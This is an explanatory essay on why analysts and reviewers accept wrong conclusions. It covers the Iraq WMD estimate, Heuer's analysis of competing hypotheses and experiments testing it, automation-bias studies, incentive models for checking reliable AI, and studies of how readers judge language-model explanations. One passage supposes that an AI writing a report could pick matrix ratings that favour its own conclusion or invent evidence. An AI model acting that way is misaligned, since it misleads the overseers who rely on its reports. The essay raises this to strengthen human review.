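Suppose there was a 60% chance that Curveball was right about the factories, and that the chance of Iraq having biological weapons was 90% if he was right and 30% if he was wrong. The overall probability is then 66% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3). An analyst who treats the factories as an established fact would put it at 90%. A policymaker who reads only that final figure cannot tell that it is 24 percentage points too high. Leaving out the doubt may even make the report easier to follow.

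### Separating the story from bad sources and pressure

Most of the error about biological weapons began with a bad source, Curveball. If he had never come forward, the agencies would probably have continued to say that Iraq could have such weapons. Coherence may explain why they believed him, but not why he lied or why nobody checked his account properly.

The claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger shows how a bad source can seem more credible when its reports fit other information. The original reporting agreed with earlier, accurate news that Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican was planning to visit Niger. But the reports of a uranium deal came from forged documents, one of which mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the forgeries as soon as it examined the papers. The CIA could have obtained copies in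 October 2002 but took months to examine them. The claim was only a minor part of the estimate, and most agencies gave it little weight.

The tubes are the best evidence that the story itself misled people, because the error didn't depend on an informant's lie and the important facts were available. Ignorance also played a part. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, a commentary on the Senate report, blamed "sheer technical incompetence", including simple numerical mistakes. The commissioners also criticised the technical work but thought the deeper cause was that analysts wanted to fit the evidence to an assumption. The CIA's refusal to look up the Italian rocket supports their view, since people who merely lacked the information would have had no reason to refuse it.

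The Department of Energy's experts rejected the tubes as evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The tubes were the main evidence, but the department still agreed that Iraq had revived the programme. It relied on weaker signs, including the uranium reports and attempts to buy magnets. The department's intelligence analyst later told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war and say" that Iraq was not rebuilding the programme, but denied any political pressure. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the overall nuclear judgment.

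The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the assessments, and every analyst it asked denied having changed a judgment under such pressure. These denials are only moderately strong evidence, since few analysts would want to admit it. The commission also had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, according to SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. Cirincione (2005) argued that the report contained evidence against its own conclusion, including the case of two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after questioning Curveball's reliability. This case suggests pressure from managers, which can make a report more coherent by removing people who disagree with it.

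Before the war, Secretary of State Colin Powell tried to remove weak claims from his speech to the United Nations, but nobody told him of the serious doubts about Curveball. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* describes a CIA officer's account of warning the agency's director, George Tenet, by telephone. Tenet reportedly answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet told the commission that he did not recall receiving such warnings.

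A single historical case cannot show how much each cause contributed to the error, but the agencies' stated confidence suggests that a lack of contradicting evidence may have played a part. They had only "moderate confidence" in the nuclear judgment, where several agencies disagreed about the main evidence. They had "high confidence" in the biological judgment, which depended largely on one man and so had little evidence to contradict it.

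### Why analysts keep their first explanation

Three years before the estimate, the CIA had published an account of how such mistakes happen, Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Heuer, a CIA veteran, used findings from psychology to explain why analysts find it hard to give up their first explanation. One chapter, *Do You Really Need More Information?*, criticised the idea that analysis is like a jigsaw, in which a clear picture emerges once enough pieces have arrived. Many pieces fit more than one picture, and analysts usually form a picture first and then select the pieces that fit it.

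Later evidence often fails to correct that picture, because people easily take in information that agrees with it and tend to overlook, distort or explain away information that does not. They do this without realising it, as the mock jurors did when their view of the evidence shifted towards their verdict. Experience may not help much either, because analysts seldom get systematic feedback, and when an event they predicted happens, they often cannot tell whether it happened for the reasons they gave.

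Heuer distinguished questions that analysts can settle mainly with data from those that depend mainly on their assumptions. To judge whether an army division is ready for combat, analysts can follow fairly well-established rules, and two people with the same data should reach similar answers. To interpret a surprising political event abroad, they may have only one incomplete report and their own beliefs about how the country works. By Heuer's distinction, whether the tubes matched Iraq's rockets was mostly a question of data, but many analysts answered it as though it depended on what Iraq's leaders wanted.

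More information can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Heuer describes an unpublished 1973 study by the psychologist Paul Slovic. Eight experienced horse-race handicappers, who predict race results, each chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts they thought most useful from a list of 88 about each horse, such as its past results and the weight it would carry. Slovic then gave them data from 40 real races, with the names removed. They predicted the first five horses in each race four times, using more of their chosen facts each time, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100%.

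Average accuracy did not change as the handicappers received more information. Three became less accurate, two became more accurate and three stayed the same, but all eight became steadily more confident. Their confidence matched their accuracy well when they had five facts, but by the end they were overconfident. The design may have exaggerated the effect. Everyone saw the same races four times, each time with more information, so some of the added confidence could have come from repetition. They had also picked the facts they considered most important first, so the later ones may have had little to add.

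A larger study had a similar result. Thirty-two psychologists read a case file about one person in four parts, and after each part they answered 25 questions to which the researchers knew the answers. Their confidence rose sharply, but their accuracy barely improved. These findings are a reason not to judge a report's quality by its length. Heuer accepted that more information can help if it corrects a mistaken assumption or gives a better value for an important factor. One specification of the Italian rocket would have helped the CIA more than many further reports about Iraq's hidden programmes.

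Overseers may not be able to learn which facts mattered by asking the analyst. In another experiment Heuer describes, stock-market analysts predicted the long-term price growth of 50 securities and then explained how they had weighed the evidence. Formulas fitted to their predictions described their judgments better than their explanations did. People tend to think they have considered many factors when only a few made much difference.

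### Standards for a written report

Congress responded to the intelligence failures over Iraq and the September 11, 2001 attacks by passing the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act required the agencies to use set procedures for examining evidence and alternatives, now called structured analytic techniques. In 2007 the Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 (revised in 2015), which sets standards for analytic reports. Several of these standards address the problems with the Iraq estimate.

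| What analysts must do | What went wrong over Iraq |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of sources | The biological judgment depended largely on a man the Americans could not question |
| Express and explain uncertainty | The agencies did not make clear how little evidence they had |
| Distinguish information from assumptions and judgments | Analysts interpreted the tubes on the assumption that Iraq was hiding a nuclear programme |
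| Consider alternatives | The CIA declined to get data that could have tested the rocket explanation |
| Argue clearly and logically | Analysts used Iraq's denial as evidence for centrifuges |
| Explain changes in judgment | Iraq "could have" biological weapons became Iraq "has" them, mostly because of one source |

The directive also assigns probability ranges to words such as "likely", which means 55% to 80%. These definitions are useful, but the experiments with the stolen money suggest that readers may still pay more attention to the story than to the number.

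Another standard is accuracy, but an overseer usually cannot check whether a judgment is accurate until events settle the question. Most of the other standards concern how analysts present their reasoning, so a report can meet them and still be wrong. Coherence even helps a report meet the requirement to argue clearly and logically. The standards on sources and assumptions are probably the most useful to an overseer, because they point to things the overseer can check outside the report.

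### Scoring explanations by the evidence against them

Heuer's best-known remedy is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst compares every piece of evidence with several explanations and keeps the one with the least evidence against it, instead of looking for evidence that supports a favourite. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer called the method a "surprisingly effective, proven process" and recommended it for controversial questions, partly because it leaves a record of what the analyst considered.

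The current version has eight steps. The analyst

1. lists all the possible hypotheses;
2. lists the important evidence;
3. rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis;
4. removes evidence that does not help to distinguish between them;
5. adds up the negative ratings;
6. checks whether a few doubtful ratings could change the result;
7. reports the conclusion and the alternatives;
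8. names future events that would support or undermine it.

The table applies the method to the tubes. The evidence is real, but the ratings are invented for illustration. They run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), with 0 for evidence that is neutral or irrelevant.

| Evidence | Centrifuges | Rockets | Civilian industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq wanted a high-strength alloy | +1 | +1 | −1 |
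| The dimensions matched Iraq's 81-millimetre rockets | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| The tolerances seemed too tight for rockets | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Iraq said the tubes were for rockets | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Iraq used a front company to buy them | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** | **−5** |

Sanctions made it hard for Iraq to import anything, so the last piece of evidence fits all three explanations, and the analyst removes it at step 4. Removing it does not change the scores, because only negative ratings count. The rocket explanation has the best score, −1. Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets gets the same rating under the first two explanations, so an analyst can no longer use it as evidence for centrifuges.

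At step 6, the analyst looks for the ratings that matter most. Suppose an analyst believes that Iraq chose the rocket's dimensions to disguise a centrifuge programme, and therefore changes the −2 for centrifuges to 0. The centrifuge hypothesis then scores 0 and ranks above the rocket hypothesis. The analyst has followed the rules, but the table now supports the wrong conclusion. A matrix makes the assumption about disguise easier for a reviewer to find, but it cannot stop an analyst from making it.

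Counting only the evidence against each hypothesis is also a problem. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives the example of one hypothesis with ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another with 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The method favours the second because its score is −1 instead of −2, although four pieces of evidence strongly support the first. The method has no step for weighing supporting evidence or how probable each hypothesis was to begin with, both of which count under Bayes' theorem.

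### Tests of the method

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes the most direct test, a randomised experiment with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation who had about 14 months' experience on average. Twenty-five of them attended a half-day course on the method and then used it on an invented problem. The other 25 solved the same problem however they liked. The analysts had to decide which of a region's four tribes a man belonged to, based on his truthful answers about himself, each tribe's share of the population, and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a particular language, were in each tribe.

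The right answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%, assuming that the 12 characteristics were independent within each tribe. Nine of the 25 trained analysts (36%) chose it, as did 8 of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33%). Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit or harm of 20 percentage points from the training.

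According to the analysts' notes, only five of the trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each tribe, while 19 counted evidence on both sides. Only three of them used the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 of the untrained analysts. Someone who weighed all 12 characteristics perfectly but ignored the population shares would find the Acanda the most probable tribe, at 36%, ahead of the Conda at 33%. But the Acanda made up only 5% of the population, and their true probability was 8%.

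Nine of the trained analysts also reached final conclusions that did not match their own matrices. All 16 untrained analysts whose notes allowed a comparison reached conclusions that followed from their earlier reasoning. An overseer should therefore not assume that a matrix attached to a report shows how the analyst reached the answer.

The training had some benefits. Dhami and colleagues found that 15 of the 25 trained analysts checked whether changing their assumptions would affect the conclusion, compared with one of the 25 untrained analysts. When Mandel and colleagues asked the same analysts how useful each characteristic was, the trained group's ratings followed the correct values much more closely (an average correlation of 0.68, against 0.17). But the trained analysts' answers were no more accurate. Their probabilities for the four tribes were off by 26 percentage points on average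 and the untrained analysts' by 21, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Simple arithmetic on the analysts' finished estimates helped more. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the trained group and 154% in the other. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each person's figures to add up to 100% and then averaged those of all 50 analysts, the error fell from 23 percentage points to 9. Averaging random numbers also reduced the error considerably, so not all of this improvement came from the analysts' knowledge. But only averaging the analysts' own figures improved the ranking of the four tribes.

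Other experiments have not shown much benefit either:

- Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested 24 people. The method reduced confirmation bias in those with no analytic experience but not in experienced analysts, who were less biased to begin with.
- Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students either an explanation of the method or general information about bias. Both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate him, and they rated his guilt about equally. Only about a third of those who had learned the method said they had used its matrix.
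- Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, report that Whitesmith found no reduction in confirmation bias or in the effects of the order of evidence. Whitesmith had adapted the scenario from the intelligence on Iraq.

Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which users of the method received two clues that always occurred together, so the second added no information. The users tended to rate the clues as separate evidence, and did so even more when the overlap was more obvious. Analysts who put Curveball's reports in separate rows of a matrix could make the same mistake, and each false report would then count against the hypothesis that Iraq had no mobile factories.

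### How defenders reply

At least one comparison favours the method. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) describes a paper from 2000 in which Robert Folker, an air force sergeant, found that the method had a significant advantage over less formal approaches. The US government's handbook for analysts calls the method highly effective with large amounts of data but, as Mandel and colleagues point out, cites no evidence for this.

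Defenders also object that the experiments are too artificial. Real analysts rarely receive a complete list of hypotheses and exact probabilities. They work from ambiguous, incomplete and sometimes deceptive reports, which is when a method for organising evidence might be most useful. Dhami and colleagues reply that they see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem would work on a harder one. That does not fully answer the objection, because a table that adds little when all the evidence fits on one page may help with hundreds of documents.

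Karvetski and Mandel tried to meet this objection with a more realistic task. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether gang members or street artists had made graffiti, using evidence described in words such as "likely" and informants with different reliability ratings. There was no known right answer, so the researchers tested whether participants' probabilities were consistent with one another and with their own reading of the evidence. The method gave no advantage on any of several measures. But the participants were not analysts, and consistent probabilities can still be wrong.

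Another possible defence is that most of the trained British analysts did not follow the method, so the experiment did not test what would happen if they had. It does show what happened after half a day of training, and real organisations may do no better. Dhami and colleagues note that the British Ministry of Defence's handbook describes a different way of scoring the evidence. Fourteen of the 25 untrained analysts drew a similar table without being asked, which would make any benefit of the table harder to detect.

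Heuer also thought the method could help groups understand why they disagree, but Dhami and colleagues found little evidence for this. None of these experiments tested whether a matrix helps reviewers reject wrong reports, which matters more to overseers. To find out, researchers would have to give reviewers right and wrong reports, some with a matrix and some without. A matrix might help a reviewer find the analyst's weakest assumption more quickly, but a neat table could also make a wrong report look more rigorous than it is.

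### Generative AI in intelligence agencies

Generative AI can now do some of an analyst's work, including summarising reports, finding patterns and suggesting hypotheses. By June 2026, people in the US intelligence community had warned that these models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, and that analysts may trust them too much because they sound authoritative. Under time pressure, an analyst might accept a model's text without checking it. Proposed safeguards include recording which parts of a report the model wrote and what prompts the analyst used, comparing several models, keeping logs for investigating mistakes, and requiring structured analytic techniques.

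The evidence for the warning is indirect. It comes from theories of how people think with tools, arguments that fluent AI text makes it hard to tell whether its source understands the subject, and research on how people rely on automated aids. None of it comes from an experiment in which intelligence analysts judged a mixture of right and wrong AI-written hypotheses. The Iraq estimate shows that experienced analysts can believe a convincing false account, but people wrote that account, so it cannot show how often analysts would accept one from a model.

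An agency could measure this using past questions whose answers it now knows. For each question, a model would write one report arguing for the true answer and another arguing for a false one. Analysts who did not know the answer would each read one report and state how confident they were in it. The agency could then compare how often they accepted a false answer with how often they did so when human analysts wrote the reports. It would also need to see whether the analysts checked the sources, because a model can invent evidence, such as the football match cited in a police dossier in Birmingham.

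The experiments on ACH give little reason to think that requiring it would be enough. A model that writes the report and fills in the matrix can choose ratings that favour its own conclusion. In the example, changing one number ranked centrifuges above rockets. A reviewer would learn more by rating the evidence before seeing the model's ratings, and by checking the original source wherever a different rating would change the answer.

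## Automated aids that gave advice without a story

Automation bias could lead a reviewer to approve a wrong report from a language model even if its story is unconvincing. Most automated aids give an alert, a score or a category with little or no explanation, so research on them shows how often people follow advice that comes without a story. A narrative has an effect of its own only if it changes that rate.

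### A flight simulator with an imperfect assistant

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes the set-up. Eighty students each flew eight flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them the gauges and map were always right.

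An omission error is a failure to respond to something the aid missed. A commission error is following the aid's instruction when other evidence contradicts it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), though they could have caught each one by glancing at the gauges or map. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

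If reviewers in another study approved 65% of wrong AI-written reports, that figure alone would not show that the narrative had misled anyone. The study would need its own comparison group of reviewers who saw the conclusions without the narrative, because pressing a button is too different from judging a report to compare the two directly.

Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. But a student who always followed the aid would have got 88 right, so human oversight added less than one correct response per 100 events.

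The students thought the aid announced about 81% of events and gave the right instruction about 82% of the time, when the true figure for both was 94%, so excessive faith in the aid does not explain these errors. Doubt helped a little, since students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

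Skitka then tested whether people overlook contrary evidence or see it but still follow the machine. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. Skitka varied the stated reliability of each source and the distance to the nearest airport across 18 versions. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.01. Most students followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that the students in the earlier simulator experiment had probably not looked at the gauges before acting. A reader of a one-sided report could be in a similar position, because the report includes neither the contrary evidence nor any information about how reliable that evidence is.

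### Radiologists with a wrong suggestion in front of them

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested 27 radiologists, who have more training than students in a simulator. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms, or X-ray images of the breast, and assigned each image a category in BI-RADS, a standard system that helps doctors decide on the next step in a patient's care. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

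| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists rejected about 20% of the right suggestions and gave the correct answer for only about 20% of the images with a wrong suggestion. If most of their other answers for those images repeated the wrong suggestion, they rejected good and bad advice at about the same rate, so they barely distinguished between the two. The very experienced radiologists did better, but still misread more than half of the images with a wrong suggestion.

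Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment also compared only right and wrong advice, so it does not show how many images the radiologists would have got right without any. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, shows that the interface included a heatmap, an overlay that displays the result on the image, so the advice was not completely bare.

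*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* compared prescribing with and without software that warns of errors. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones increased them by 86.6%. If both changes are relative to the same unaided error rate, the software reduces total errors as long as it is right more than about 60% of the time (0.866/(0.588 + 0.866) ≈ 0.60). If it were right 98% of the time, it would reduce errors by about 56%. An organisation can therefore be right to adopt an aid even if its staff become worse at catching the errors that remain.

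In breast screening, AI support has both helped and hurt cancer detection. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, described by Sánchez, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. But in a small study of ten British readers, the median detection rate for cancers the AI missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

### Why people check a reliable aid less

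Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that attention plays a central role in both. People grow complacent about an aid when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. In the flight simulator, checking a gauge meant looking away from the target. Most checks only confirmed what the aid had already announced, while looking away could immediately make the tracking worse. People in this position have good reason to check less often, and they have no reason to start checking again if they never notice the errors they miss.

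If an aid is right 98% of the time, a reviewer who checks everything will find one error in every 50 outputs on average, and has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of checking 50 in a row without finding any. Finding an error takes about eight minutes of checking on average if each check is a ten-second look at a gauge, but about 200 hours, or five working weeks, if each check means spending four hours verifying a report.

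Suppose the reviewer saves time by checking one report in ten. About ten of every 500 reports will be wrong, and the reviewer will catch one and approve the other nine. Once that one is corrected, 98.2% of the reports are right, compared with 98% if nobody had checked. A manager who looks only at overall accuracy could hardly tell this reviewer from one who approves everything unread.

People who see an aid's outputs one at a time can also fail to notice that the aid is bad. Sánchez describes a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used the system before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers then examined 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Individual doctors could not have worked out these rates because they saw the alerts patient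 by patient.

Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts, and both individuals and teams, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. If competition for attention causes the bias, ordering people to check everything does not remove the cause, because they still have their other tasks. In a second simulator experiment, with 144 students, Skitka told some of them that they *must* verify every instruction from the aid. This had no significant effect on their errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction or giving the pilot a co-pilot.

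Teaching students about omission and commission errors helped somewhat. Students with this training followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. This may be because people can check a wrong instruction, but nothing prompts them to look for an event the aid has missed.

Warnings can also make people more alert to errors. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of participants who had been told about AI error said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. Training may thus reduce automation bias without preventing it. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that calling the problem "over-reliance" encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all of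 its causes.

### What it costs to make checking worthwhile

A reviewer with plenty of time may still have little to gain from checking. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School describe one version of this problem, the human-AI contracting paradox, in which an employer must pay more to keep people checking an AI as it becomes more reliable. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that managers may respond by delaying the AI's adoption, letting it run unchecked or choosing a less reliable one that keeps people alert.

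Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general form of the result. In a simple version, the AI is wrong with probability *p*, and a reviewer who checks its output catches an error with probability *q*. Without checking, the output is right with probability 1 − *p*. Checking raises this by *pq*. If the employer pays an amount *R* for each output that proves right, checking earns the reviewer an extra *Rpq* on average. This covers the cost of the effort, *c*, only if

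*R* ≥ *c* / (*pq*)

Suppose checking a report takes effort that the reviewer values at $10 and catches 80% of errors. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the employer must pay at least $125 for each correct report to make checking worthwhile. The payment rises to $625 if the AI is wrong 2% of the time and to $12,500 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Most of that money rewards the reviewer for work the AI got right by itself. Yin and colleagues show that spot checks and bonuses for high overall accuracy do not solve the problem. Under any payment rule that depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as AI errors become rarer.

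The theorem assumes that reviewers care only about pay and effort, and that the employer cannot fine them. In the example with a 2% error rate, a $625 fine for each missed error would create the same incentive as the $625 payment, and would cost a diligent reviewer only $2.50 per report on average. Few employers could impose such a fine, but the risk of losing a job or a professional licence may have a similar effect. Many reviewers also want to do their work well, though Wharton's article casts doubt on whether professional norms are enough when the AI rarely fails.

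Yin and colleagues propose that the employer give the reviewer some outputs it knows are wrong and pay a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. If 5% of reports contain a planted error, a $250 bonus makes checking worth $10 per report (0.05 × 0.8 × $250), however reliable the AI is. The employer then pays about $10 per report in bonuses instead of more than $600. Reviewers would also see errors more often. With an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, nearly 7% of reports would contain an error, so a reviewer who spends four hours on each report would meet one about every 58 hours instead of every 200. However, the planted errors must resemble real ones, or reviewers may learn to spot only the planted ones.

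People respond to incentives, but not always in the way the employer wants. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), 180 people classified images with advice from an AI. Dynamic incentives made them less likely to rely on the AI when they shouldn't and improved their joint performance with it, while static incentives led people to exploit the scheme. Besides pay, people's effort depends on how good they think the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how mistaken beliefs about an AI's ability can prevent a better AI from producing better joint results.

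### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

People might accept wrong advice just as readily from a person. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece that tested how much the source matters. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. The mark was too harsh in some cases, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too generous in others, where only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own marks.

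When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' marks were off by an average of 1.39 points if it was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 if it was labelled as an AI's. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.30 points, which made the error 22% larger with the AI label. When the 5 was too generous, the average errors were 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

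A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been off by three points, so teachers removed only about half of the error on the harsh marks, even when they thought a colleague had suggested them. The suggested mark may have influenced them more than its label did, though no group graded the work without a suggestion. These teachers made errors even though all the evidence they needed was on the same page, unlike the students who chose between the computer and the gauges.

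The teachers rated the AI as less able and less fair than a colleague. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou says that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh mark made the AI look competent. But the teachers rated the AI after they had graded, so some may have been justifying a mark they had already given.

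Other evidence suggests that labeling advice as coming from an AI matters even less. In an experiment described by Sánchez, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Telling reviewers that a machine wrote a report is therefore unlikely to make them much more careful.

### When people ignore the machine

People also reject advice from algorithms more accurate than themselves, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people gave an AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy rather than underestimating the AI's.

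Suppose a question has two possible answers, a person is right 70% of the time and an AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, either the AI is right and the person wrong (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27) or the person is right and the AI wrong (0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07). The AI is therefore right in 79% of disagreements (0.27/0.34). A person who wrongly believes that they are also right 90% of the time will think both answers are equally likely whenever they disagree with the AI, and will ignore a lot of good advice without doubting the AI at all.

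Agarwal and colleagues also found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, even though they gave its advice too little weight. The best arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with its predictions. But showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way.

*Effects of generative AI errors on user reliance across task difficulty* (2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people could use an AI to make diagrams, with an error rate of 10%, 30% or 50%. The more errors people saw, the less they used the AI. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

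These results suggest that people are more likely to follow a wrong aid when its errors are hard to notice, when checking takes attention away from other work and when they have no firm opinion of their own. They also suggest that people are more likely to reject a good aid when they already have an answer they trust or have seen the aid fail. This is one reason to have reviewers make their own judgment before they see the aid's advice, as some later experiments did. A councillor reading a report on the bus operator's finances is probably more at risk of following a wrong aid, because the councillor is unlikely to have estimated the bankruptcy risk independently and would need hours with the accounts to find an error. Written reasons could make the councillor more likely to accept a wrong conclusion, but they also provide claims to check, which a bare score does not.

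## Readers who trusted longer and better-presented answers

Unlike most automated aids, a language model usually explains its answer. The reader has to judge from the explanation how likely the answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people do this, using questions whose answers the researchers knew.

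### How sure the model was and how sure its readers were

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test that runs from high-school to professional level, and got 55% and 50% right. A small version of OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions and got 63% right. In total, 301 people in the United States took part, and 122 of them read the explanations that the models wrote by default. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

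The researchers also measured the model's own confidence, which the readers did not see. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, so for the multiple-choice questions the researchers used the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true".

To measure calibration, they sorted the estimates into bands by confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right:

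calibration error = sum over bands of (share of estimates in the band) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a reader is about 90% confident in each of 30 answers and about 50% confident in each of 10 others, and 18 of the first group and 5 of the second are right. Confidence is off by 30 percentage points in the first group and by none in the second. The first group contains three-quarters of the answers, so the calibration error is 0.75 × 30, or 22.5 points. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

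| | Model's own confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (points)** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
| PaLM 2 | 15.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| **Discrimination** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' error and the model's. It was 16 points for GPT-3.5 and 14 for PaLM 2, mostly because readers were overconfident, but only about 2 points for GPT-4o. The discrimination gap was more consistent across the three models, at 0.14 to 0.19. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but little of that information reached the readers. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did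 no better than the rest.

The researchers had deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about. GPT-4o got 85% right on a broader sample of trivia, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident here. This selection cannot explain the result for PaLM 2, which did about as badly on the full test (51%) as on the selected questions.

### More words and more confidence

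The other 179 people read answers that varied in length and stated confidence. The researchers told the models to say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long versions, depending on the model, 24 to 34 for the short ones and 9 for those with no explanation. The researchers used all nine combinations for every question, showing them to different people, so neither the length nor the wording indicated whether the answer was right.

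Readers were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which Steyvers and colleagues treat as moderate evidence of no effect.

The researchers think readers judged the explanations superficially, using length as a cue. But the long explanations also contained more reasons, so readers may have responded to those instead of length. Extra reasons, like coherence, are weak evidence when a model can supply them for wrong answers as well as right ones.

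### Matching the words to the model's confidence

The phrase "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence a good deal, so Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if a model's wording reflected its internal confidence. They went back to the 179 people's estimates and kept only those for answers whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" from 65% to 75%, and "sure" above 75%. Calibration and discrimination improved for all three models (last column of the table).

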